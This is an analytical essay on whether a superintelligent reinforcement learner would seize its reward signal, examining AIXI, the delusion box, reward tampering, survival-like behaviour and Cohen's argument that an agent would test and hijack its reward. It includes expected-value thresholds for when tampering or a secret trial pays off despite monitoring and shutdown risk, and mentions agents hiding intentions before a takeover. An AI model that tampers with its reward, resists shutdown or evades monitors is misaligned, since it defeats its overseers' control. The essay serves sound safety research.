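# Whether a superintelligent agent would seek to control its reward signal: the models of agency behind the claim

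## What does the claim say, and what does it take an agent to be?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system called the agent learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers that score what it does. Designers choose the rewards so that an agent that collects a lot of reward also does the intended job. Since the 2000s, a number of writers on AI safety have claimed that a sufficiently capable agent would, instead of doing the job, take control of whatever produces the rewards and set them as high as they go. They usually make this claim about a superintelligent agent, one that reasons and plans far better than any human. They derive it from a model of agency, which is a mathematical description of what an agent aims at and how it picks its actions.

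### The loop, the policy and AIXI

The model starts from a loop that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step the agent receives some information about its surroundings and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, along with new information, and the cycle repeats. One example is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its goal is specified entirely by its rewards, which are +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

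A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history of actions and inputs. Comparing two policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, usually by discounting them. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the sum the discounted return. A reward eleven steps away counts for about a third as much as one on the next step if $\gamma = 0.9$, and about nine tenths as much if $\gamma = 0.99$. Since the agent usually cannot be sure what will follow from its actions, it weights each possible return by its probability. The weighted average is the policy's expected value, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value.

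That leaves open where the probabilities come from. AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, supplies an answer that assumes very little about the world. AIXI treats every computer program that could generate its inputs as a hypothesis about its environment. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed so far and weights the rest by simplicity, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Then it follows the policy with the highest weighted return:

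$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} \sum_{k \geq 1} \gamma^{k-1}\, r_{t+k}(q, \pi)$$

Here $q$ runs over the programs that fit the history up to the present step $t$, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $r_{t+k}(q,\pi)$ is the reward that $q$ would deliver $k$ steps from now if the agent followed the policy $\pi$. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) builds up the same agent in three separate equations. No computer could run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute the sum over all programs exactly. AIXI is useful as a limiting case, because if it does something its designers would hate, the reason is not a lack of intelligence.

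The formula sums only $r$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the original form of AIXI covers only agents that "maximize an external reward signal", and they extend the definition to agents with other goals.

### Two things called "reward"

Sometimes a reward is a way of writing down a preference between courses of events, with numbers assigned so that the preferred courses get higher totals. No device has to emit these numbers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest method. If every history already has a utility, the reward for a new event is the utility of the history with the event added, minus the utility of the history without it. An action can change which history comes about, but the utility of each history is fixed.

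At other times a reward is a signal, a number that some mechanism produces and passes to the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this mechanism the reward process. It typically includes a reward function, often a program on a nearby computer, and the sensors that feed it information. It may also include a channel through which people update the program. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would reflect how well the job is done, from the observed reward, which is what the process outputs. Because the process is physical, the agent's actions can interfere with it and so change the observed reward.

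The can-collecting robot shows how much these two readings differ. Suppose a light sensor in its bin trips whenever something drops past, and a circuit turns each trip into +1. The robot discovers that it can trip the sensor by waving its gripper. Under either reading the robot "maximises reward", but an hour of waving is worth nothing if "+1" is shorthand for "one more can in the bin is better", and may be worth more than a week of collecting cans if "+1" is the output of the circuit.

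The well-known reward hypothesis makes it easy to confuse the two meanings. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits it to Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis is that one can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of the expected cumulative sum of "a received scalar signal". Because it is about goals, it seems to describe an agent's preferences, but the words "received" and "signal" suggest a physical input. Bowling and colleagues noticed part of this ambiguity, which is whether the agent works out the signal from its own observations or an outside observer, such as the designer, supplies it.

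They then proved when some assignment of rewards can reproduce an agent's or a designer's preferences between histories (strictly, between probability distributions over histories). The preferences must meet five conditions. Four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and require, for example, that the preferences compare every pair of options and never run in a circle. The fifth, which governs delay, requires that putting the same event in front of two histories scale the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on the event. Each event can be given a reward and a discount that together match the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. Without such conditions the hypothesis fails. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that no single reward number that depends only on the latest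 step can express certain natural tasks, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that call for caution about risk.

These results concern how goals can be represented. Even where the theorem applies, it provides a reward function without implying that any physical mechanism produces the rewards. Someone who wants to see Rome can be described as maximising a reward that equals 1 in Rome, but there is still no stored reward value for them to overwrite. So an argument that moves from "every goal can be written as reward" to "every capable agent would seize its reward signal" uses "reward" in two senses, first for a mathematical description of a goal and then for a physical signal.

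Sutton and Barto exclude the problem from their framework by how they define the agent's boundary. They count the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's body, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Someone who builds a robot still has to ensure that it can't change that computation arbitrarily.

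### The argument in five premises

With "reward" meaning the signal, the claim rests on five premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions for their expected consequences.
2. It ranks consequences by the reward it will receive.
3. Its actions can reach the process that produces the reward.
4. It knows this, or can learn it.
5. Taking control of that process has a higher expected return than doing the task.

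Given all five premises, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Majha and colleagues call wireheading, an old name for taking over one's own reward, "almost by definition" the most sensible course for a reinforcement learner that wants to maximise reward. Any real disagreement therefore has to be about the premises.

The second premise is the only one that intelligence does not support. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) specifies an agent's aims with a utility function, which can give each history of actions and inputs any score from 0 to 1. A reward maximiser is the special case in which the utility equals the latest reward. Being more intelligent does not make an agent more likely to be this special case. Greater capability does make the later premises easier to satisfy, because the agent can reach more of the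 world, understands more about how its rewards arise, and is more likely to succeed if it tries to interfere. Superintelligence is therefore a reason to expect an agent to seize its reward only if someone has already established that the agent is after reward.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the numbers. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the task gives an average of 0.6 per step, and taking control means ten steps with no reward followed by 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the task is worth 60 and control is worth about 90. With a discount factor of 0.9, the task is worth 6 and control only about 3.5, so the agent keeps working. The two options are equal at a discount factor of about 0.95. If a failed attempt means no reward ever again, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 needs roughly a two-in-three chance of success before the attempt is worth making.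 The premise is false for an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state, because, as Everitt and colleagues note, such an agent has no reason to tamper with it.

Designers who use reward in the ordinary way are in effect betting that this fifth premise is false. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) sets out a recipe for building a general AI by reinforcement learning, and one step is to ensure that solving the task leads to more reward than the agent could get otherwise. A weak agent's alternatives are a few bad moves, but an agent that can write software and persuade people has many more, and nobody can list them all in advance.

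Much of the formal literature uses a slightly weaker version of the full argument. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. This covers the third premise and part of the fifth, but leaves out what the agent knows. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and add that such goals will matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them.

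### What an agent might alter

There are three different things an agent could change, and the argument does not treat them alike.

The agent could change the reward function, the rule that turns information into reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, installing a reward function that always gives the maximum reward.

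The agent could also leave the rule alone and falsify its inputs. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at the destination. The rule still rewards arriving, but the car stops driving because it appears to have arrived. The general version is Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before receiving them. Writing a high number directly into the reward channel fits here too, since it leaves the rule unchanged, although Everitt and his co-authors group it with changes to the reward function.

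The remaining target is the agent's own utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and whose utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a certain command instead of a move, which replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Changing the reward function and falsifying the inputs are both reward tampering, because both increase the agent's reward. The chess agent's self-modification doesn't increase its reward, which still depends on the chess; it only makes the agent stop caring about reward. The agent did care before the change, so by the second premise it should have judged a future in which it stops trying to win as bad. The five premises therefore give no reason to expect this kind of self-modification, and they may count against it; Stephen Omohundro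 argued in 2008 that capable agents would in general protect their goals. Writers have used "wireheading" for all three alterations, so an example of one can be mistaken for evidence of another. The word is clearer if it covers only reward tampering.

### Where the idea came from

The name comes from an experiment on rats. James Olds let a rat with an electrode in its brain wander an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Later rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. Some pressed it for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour,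 according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook figure that draws on a 1956 article by Olds.

The rat experiments are good evidence that a physical reward mechanism can be activated directly, and that an animal will work for the result even when this interferes with what the mechanism normally serves. They are weak evidence for the rest of the argument, because the experimenters implanted the electrode and the rats learned what the lever did by pressing it. Their behavior can be explained without foresight, whereas the agent in the claim has to work out in advance that something like an electrode is possible and then obtain one.

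The version about ideal agents grew up around AIXI. In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening the humans who give them, and that where there were no such humans, AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly. He thought AIXI would probably not hack its feedback, because doing so was unlikely to help it survive in the long run, and he compared it to people who stay off hard drugs. He was objecting to the fifth premise, since he accepted that AIXI seeks reward but denied that hacking is the way to get the most of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed, and before 2011 he was arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and would then stop doing whatever its users were trying to train it to do.

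Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered a related problem in 2007 while designing agents that can rewrite their own code, including their reward function. Everitt and colleagues think he may have been the first to come across reward-function tampering. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much wider readership. Bostrom argues that an agent that wants high reward for as long as possible has reason, even after it controls its reward signal, to acquire resources and guard the signal against anyone who might switch it off. Wyeth and Hutter made a similar point in 2025, writing that AIXI would "arguably" seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose to give it.

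### Three senses of "coherent"

Whether the claim rests on a coherent model of agency depends on the standard used to judge coherence, because a model can meet one standard and fail another.

The weakest requirement is that the definitions do not contradict each other, so that some agent, at least a mathematical one, could satisfy them all. Models of self-altering agents can fail even this requirement. For example, an agent's actions might include switching to any policy. A policy assigns an action to every history, and histories contain past actions, which now include choices among policies. The set of policies would then have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. Everitt, Filan and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent choose only among policies that have names, such as computer programs, and they accept that some policies then have no name.

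A model may also be coherent in the sense of being stable under the agent's own choices, meaning that an agent that fits the model and has the power to change itself will still fit it afterwards. There is no contradiction in a reward maximiser that would choose to stop being one. But a theory that describes it as a reward maximiser can predict its first move and perhaps nothing later, which is a serious weakness in a theory about what such agents eventually do.

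The most demanding sense is that the model applies to real agents. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call AIXI "dualistic" because it stands outside its world and interacts with it only through fixed channels. This is hard to reconcile with the third premise, which requires an agent whose actions reach the machinery behind its own reward. Training a real system with reward adjusts it to behave in ways that earned reward in the past. We can't tell from the definition of AIXI whether the trained system predicts its future reward and picks its actions accordingly, as the first two premises require.

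## Would an ideal reward maximiser take over its own reward signal?

Some of the programs that AIXI counts as possible environments contain a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared several kinds of ideal agent and argued that a reward maximiser would use the device. They also argued that if the world could damage the agent, the reward maximiser would behave just like an agent that cares only about surviving.

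### A universal agent

Their agent is AIXI with its fixed parts made adjustable. A utility function $u$ takes the place of the reward. A weighting $w$ settles how much the score counts at each future step, and a prior $\rho$ gives the agent's initial probability for every program that might be its environment. If the history so far is $h$, the value of taking action $a$ at step $t$ is

$$V_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\Big[\, w(t, |hao|)\, u(hao) + \max_{a'} V_t(haoa') \Big]$$

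Here $o$ ranges over the possible next observations, and $|hao|$ is the length of the history after $o$ arrives. For each $o$, the agent adds the utility of the lengthened history to the value of the best action from there on, then weights the total by the probability of $o$. It takes the action with the highest value.

In the reward-seeking version, every observation contains a reward between 0 and 1 along with other information, and the utility is again the latest reward. The weighting counts every step equally up to a fixed horizon and ignores everything later. With AIXI's prior, which favours short programs, this agent becomes AIXI. But Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments work for any prior $\rho$, so changing the prior would not by itself stop the agent from deluding itself.

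### The delusion box and its bound

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world as it would otherwise appear, and a delusion box that sits between this world and the agent. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The inner environment receives $a^e_t$ and responds with an observation $o^e_t$. The box receives $d_t$, which is a program, and runs it on that observation, so the agent sees

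$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At the start the program leaves everything unchanged. The can-collecting robot could reach for a can and, in the same action, send the box a program that passes the camera image through untouched and replaces the reward with 1. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nobody in it can discover the tampering and react. (Later work changed this design. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the distorting function part of the state of the world, so that the agent tampers by, for example, altering its reward sensor.)

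When does the reward-seeking agent use the box? Let $P$ be its probability that a box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward per step that it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. If it tries the box, it gets 1 per step if the box is real and at worst 0 if not:

$$V_{\text{use}} \geq P \cdot 1$$

If it abstains, it gets $\bar r$ in a world with a box. Ring and Orseau generously allow it the maximum reward in a world without one:

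$$V_{\text{abstain}} \leq P\,\bar r + (1 - P)\cdot 1$$

Using the box is certainly better once $P > P\,\bar r + 1 - P$, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that expects no reward from honest work ($\bar r = 0$) will use the box once it thinks a box is more likely than not, if not sooner. This probability threshold rises to about 0.67 at $\bar r = 0.5$ and 0.91 at $\bar r = 0.9$. At $\bar r = 1$ the probability would have to exceed 1, so the bound never applies.

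The agent may well switch earlier than this, because the derivation favours abstaining. If honest work yields a reward of $\bar r$ whether or not a box exists, abstaining is worth $\bar r$ rather than something close to 1, and the agent tries the box as soon as $P$ exceeds $\bar r$. The threshold then falls from 0.5 to 0 for an agent that expects no reward from honest work, but only from 0.91 to 0.9 for one that expects 0.9.

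The bound does not include a discount factor. In the earlier example, the agent had to go ten steps without reward to gain control, so the outcome depended on its patience, but the delusion box works at once and the agent gives up no reward to reach it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a modern counterpart in which the agent knows that the box is there. It assumes that one action is available in every state and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while task actions yield at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. Tampering forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. One task action followed by the best possible future is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is positive for every discount factor, so taking even one task action is worse than tampering forever.

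Africa and Ting also trained two small language models to grade their own answers, using the grades as the reward. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Its accuracy reached about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside measure. This confirms that the incentive can shape a real system, but the model need not have planned anything, because training can reinforce high grades that a model happens to give.

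### Which premises the model supplies

Ring and Orseau's model derives only one of the five premises behind the claim, namely that taking control has a higher expected return than doing the task. It assumes three others. The value formula makes the agent choose by expected consequences, the choice of $u$ makes it rank those consequences by reward received, and the box lets it control the reward. The derived premise also depends heavily on the design of the box, which carries no penalty, works immediately and permanently, and can't be detected. A reward process that was hard to reach or guarded by people would need a separate calculation.

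The remaining premise is that the agent knows about the box or can learn about it. Nobody tells the agent that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume, in a footnote, that it has already explored enough for $P$ to be "as high as needed". Hibbard restates this as saying that exploring can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1. That seems right for an agent that explores, but a reward maximiser may have little reason to. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an agent with AIXI's kind of prior learns the value of the policy it is following, but generally doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. AIXI explores too little because it gives more weight to present rewards than to future ones. If it settled early into a routine that gave a reward of 0.9 per step, it might never gather enough evidence to raise $P$ above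 0.91.

AIXI already has unlimited computing power, so more would not help, but better initial information would. An agent that has read about computers and reward sensors may start with a high $P$ and need few experiments. This is probably the more realistic case for a superintelligent system, but the knowledge then comes from what the agent has read and does not follow from its being an ideal reward maximiser.

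Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" rather than theorems and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they can. Hibbard notes that their arguments about delusion, though written formally, are not complete proofs. Some later writers treat the conclusion as settled. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". In the argument about the reward-seeking agent, the inequalities are fine, and the weak point is the assumption about exploration.

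### Agents that seek something other than reward

An obvious response is to build an agent that doesn't seek reward. Ring and Orseau tried three such agents, which differ from the reward-seeker only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on the future | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | Equal up to a fixed horizon | Yes, overwriting only the reward |
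| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | Halves with each step of delay | Yes, if faking success is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the observation, otherwise 0 | Equal up to a fixed horizon | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of the history | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

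Suppose the can-collecting robot has the goal of seeing a "bin full" light come on. It can fill the bin, or it can program the box to put a glowing light into its camera image. Ring and Orseau define the goal by observations alone, so both routes earn exactly the same utility and only speed separates them. If the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes $n$ steps and honest success takes $l$ steps, the agent uses the box no later than when

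$$P > 2^{\,n - l}$$

If faking success takes four steps and achieving it takes ten, a probability of about 0.016 is enough. If faking saves only one step, the required probability rises to 0.5. If faking is no quicker, the bound gives no reason to use the box.

So an agent can delude itself even without a reward signal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes this to the utility functions of the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents, which depend only on the observations in an agent's history and ignore its actions, including the programs it sent to the box. Hibbard's remedy was to define goals over the agent's learned model of the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he says that the box is a precise analogy to the rat experiments only for reward-seeking agents. He considers it a natural extension of the idea for agents without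 a reward signal.

The prediction-seeking agent deludes itself because the real world is hard to predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the probability it had assigned to environments consistent with its history, so it would make roughly 100 mistakes learning an environment with prior probability $2^{-100}$. The set of environments that contain a box has a higher prior probability than the one true environment, so the agent needs fewer mistakes to become convinced that a box exists than to learn everything else. It can then have the box output a simple pattern and predict every later observation correctly.

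This agent and the goal-seeker have to overwrite their observations, so they stop receiving information about the world. The reward-seeker overwrites only its reward signal. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, except that the reward-seeker can still reason and receive information from the world. A deluded reward-seeker would therefore remain as capable of acting on the world as before.

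The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, tries to reach a history that it would initially have thought very improbable, because such a history rules out many candidate environments. The box is little use for this because its output comes from a program the agent wrote. Unlike observations from the inner environment, that output can't rule out any of the environments that contain a box. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows its environment and expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

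*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that their result holds if box programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. A program that flips coins would make the history ever more improbable without teaching the agent anything. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* describes the same weakness in a closely related agent that seeks entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Noise distracts this agent in environments with chance events. An information-seeking agent avoids the problem because it values an observation by how much it expects the observation to change its beliefs about which environment is true, so it places no value on coin flips that have the same probabilities in every candidate environment.

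Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. This conclusion seems too strong. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialised for the range of jobs people would want an AI to do, and an agent that tries to learn everything could do considerable harm in the process. The comparison is more useful for explaining why the other three agents use the box. A convenient stream of inputs can satisfy each of their utility functions, and a reward signal is only the simplest example.

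### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far the agent risks nothing by using the box, because nothing can happen to it. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau move the agent's code into the inner environment, which can read and change it. An outside computer of unlimited speed still runs whatever code is there. Each action now also includes the agent's proposal for its next version, and the environment returns the version that will run.

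Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent for comparison. Its utility is 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Learning about the world helps it avoid danger, but they argue that in some environments it will stop exploring. Their example is a world in which one of two actions deletes the agent's code for a single step. Once the agent believes it is likely enough to be in such a world, it never tries that action again, even if the danger has since passed.

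The reward-seeker is equivalent to this survival agent under two special conditions. First, the only programs that can ever occupy the agent's place are the original agent and a "simpleton" that repeats one fixed action and sets the box to output 0. Second, the agent can still receive everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, while the box feeds it a false one, so it loses no information by tampering. The argument also concerns an optimal agent that already knows its environment.

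Under these conditions, the optimal agent keeps the box set to give a reward of 1 while its original code is running, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton has replaced that code. The reward therefore matches the survival agent's utility function, which equals 1 exactly when the code is intact. Since both agents also look equally far ahead, they behave identically. Ring and Orseau infer from this special case that real reward-seeking agents with access to a delusion box can "under reasonable circumstances" behave like survival agents.

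The reward-seeker's reason to protect its code depends largely on the simpleton setting the reward to 0. If the replacement program left the box at 1, the rewards would keep coming and the original agent would have no reason to protect its code, because it does so only to the extent that future reward depends on that code. Ring and Orseau's companion paper contains a roughly similar offer, the "Simpleton Gambit". Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, describes it as a Faustian deal in which the agent receives maximal utility in exchange for becoming a simpleton. Whether an agent would accept a new utility function is a separate question.

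The agent's behaviour also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing inputs, which leaves some probability unassigned. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is worth the same as receiving a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive expected return. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death. On a scale from −1 to 0, an agent with a perfect delusion box would be indifferent between using it forever and dying at once, since both are worth 0. Ring and Orseau's scale runs from 0 to 1, so replacement by the simpleton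 has the lowest possible value.

The interpretation of missing probability as death is questionable. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and they offer an alternative in which missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. But the point about the reward scale doesn't depend on this interpretation. Any model has to include a value to the agent of its own destruction, and whether the agent protects itself will depend on that value.

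Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to match the optimal one in the limit. Martin and his co-authors give some reason for doubt. An AIXI that keeps surviving risky steps becomes increasingly confident that its surroundings are safe, because only its own death would prove otherwise. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. A learning reward-seeker could therefore guard itself less carefully than one that knew the real odds.

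Like Bostrom, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) starts from the agent's need to guard against being switched off. It adds that the agent would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. This goes well beyond the 2011 equivalence. In Ring and Orseau's model, nobody can see how the agent has programmed the box, so the agent has no reason to hide its intentions. The argument for deception needs further assumptions, including that people would notice the tampering and try to stop it, and that the agent foresees this. These assumptions are plausible enough for a real system, but they need separate support.

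The other agents fit the survival pattern less closely. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding or by eliminating threats, and then use the box, or it might decide that pursuing the goal honestly is quicker. The prediction-seeker faces a dilemma because it must watch the world to stay safe, but doing so leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code to keep choosing intelligently, but Ring and Orseau argue that it never reduces to a survival agent, because survival alone doesn't bring it knowledge.

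### Defining which agents are vulnerable

Ring and Orseau analysed particular agents, whereas Majha and colleagues looked for a general definition, based on how an agent's behaviour changes when it gains access to its own parts. They draw the agent and its surroundings as a diagram whose arrows show what can affect what. In a *dualistic* agent, the only arrow from the action leads to the state of the environment. Any other agent is *partially embedded*, such as one whose actions can directly alter its observations, its reward signal or the functions that produce them.

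For an environment $q$, let $\Pi_D(q)$ be the policies of the dualistic agent and $\Pi_P(q)$ those of the partially embedded one. The environment is *non-simple* if neither set contains every possible policy. A partially embedded agent is then

- *wirehead-vulnerable* if $\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$ in every non-simple environment;
- *strongly wirehead-vulnerable* if $\Pi_D(q) \cap \Pi_P(q) = \emptyset$ in every non-simple environment.

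The first kind of agent may sometimes tamper, while the second always does. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear how to tell the two apart reliably.

These definitions deliberately leave out reward so that they can cover every model of intelligence, but this makes them broad. An agent that improved its own observation function, say by correcting a badly calibrated camera, could count as vulnerable, and the paper concedes that the definition may include some desirable behaviour of this sort. The sets also have to contain only the policies an agent would choose, rather than all those available to it, or an agent that never touched its delusion box would count as vulnerable. Working out what an agent would choose requires knowing its utility function and its beliefs, so the definitions can label the result of an analysis like Ring and Orseau's but can't replace it.

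The diagrams are more useful because they show which kinds of tampering would benefit the agent. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent can gain by changing its reward signal or reward function, but has no incentive to falsify its observations. If the reward function takes observations as its input, the agent can also gain by falsifying them. Majha and colleagues tested these predictions with AIXI-like agents in small grid worlds, using software from *AIXIjs* (2017). That project already had a world with a special tile that, once visited, sets every later reward to the largest number the program can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. Majha and colleagues added tiles that corrupt the reward function, the observations or the observation function. The agents tampered in each case, though those with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. With a long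 enough planning horizon, they took it consistently. This is consistent with the idea that more capable reward-seekers are more likely to find a way to tamper. The original tile doesn't test whether tampering is worth what the agent gives up to do it, because a reward of $10^{16}$ is far larger than any other in the grid.

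## Can an agent learn from reward that reward stands for something else?

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker uses the delusion box once it thinks the box is likely enough to exist. They assumed that the agent would become that confident but did not explain how. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) offer an explanation in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Designers use reward to tell an agent that something in the world is good, but everything the agent has observed also fits the hypothesis that the reward itself is the goal. Cohen and his co-authors argue that a capable agent would notice both possibilities, test which is correct, and then take control of the signal.

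### Two explanations for the same rewards

The main example, from Cohen and Hutter's article in The Decoder, is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The number is always accurate, so the designers have not chosen a bad measure of success.

Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. Reward equals the number on the box under the world hypothesis, and the number the camera sees under the signal hypothesis. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. Their predictions differ only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a piece of paper with a 1 written on it.

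An agent that tries this will receive a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, which refutes the world hypothesis. Any such experiment will have the same result, because the agent's reward is whatever arrives through the camera. It is hard to teach the agent otherwise. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen considers a button that operators press to mark a reward as false. The agent could then conclude that reward equals the camera's input unless someone presses the button, which is a slightly more complicated signal hypothesis that still fits all the data.

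The experiment refutes only a prediction about which reward number the agent will receive. It gives the agent no evidence about what the designers wanted, because the agent wrote the number itself. The difference between the number and what the designers wanted matters to an agent that treats reward as evidence about a goal, but not to a reward maximiser, which is trying to maximise the number.

### What the agent has to be like

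Cohen's argument in the interview rests on six assumptions, and four of them are needed to get as far as the experiment.

He first assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out quickly what scores points. If people can think of the signal hypothesis, such an agent should too. This seems right for an agent that has to learn new tasks as it goes, though a narrow system can do one job well without forming hypotheses about where its rewards come from.

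Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. He doesn't consider this inevitable, and he has designed an agent that violates the assumption. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan this way unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

The third assumption is that the agent has no strong prior bias towards the world hypothesis. A chess program probably has such a bias, because "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than a theory that includes a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a reward that depends on the computer's state. But for an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its work, the signal hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen suggests that designers might deliberately build in a large bias, and would like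 people to study whether that is feasible.

The fourth assumption is that experiments are cheap.

### What one trial is worth

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left. Honest work yields 0.8 per step under both hypotheses. Seizing the signal yields 1 per step if the signal hypothesis is true and 0 if the world hypothesis is true. The agent assigns probability $p$ to the signal hypothesis.

Honest work throughout is worth 80, and seizing the signal for good is worth $100p$. If the agent had to choose once and for all, it would need $p$ to be above 0.8. But suppose it can seize the signal for one step, see what happens, and go back to work if the reward is 0. A successful trial leads to a total of 100 and a failed one to $99 \times 0.8 = 79.2$, so the trial is worth making when

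$$100p + 79.2(1-p) > 80, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{0.8}{20.8} \approx 0.038$$

A probability of success of about 4% is enough to justify trying the box, because success gains 20 and failure loses only 0.8. Ring and Orseau's bound compares using the box forever with never using it, so it makes the agent seem much less willing to use the box than an agent that can experiment.

Punishing failure changes the condition to $p/(1-p) > k/25$, where $k$ is the number of steps of honest work it would take to earn the reward the agent loses in a failed trial, including the reward forgone during the trial.

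| Cost of a failed trial | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| One step of honest work | 4% |
| 10 steps | 29% |
| 25 steps | 50% |
| All 100 steps (the agent cannot go back) | 80% |

These figures assume that people punish the agent only when the trial fails. If they might notice any trial and switch the agent off, it can lose even when the signal hypothesis is true. If the chance of being switched off after the trial step is 10%, the probability the agent must assign to the hypothesis to justify a trial rises from 4% to about 46%. If the chance is much above 20%, no level of confidence justifies the trial. Good monitoring could therefore deter an agent that fully understood its situation, if it had no secret way to experiment. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

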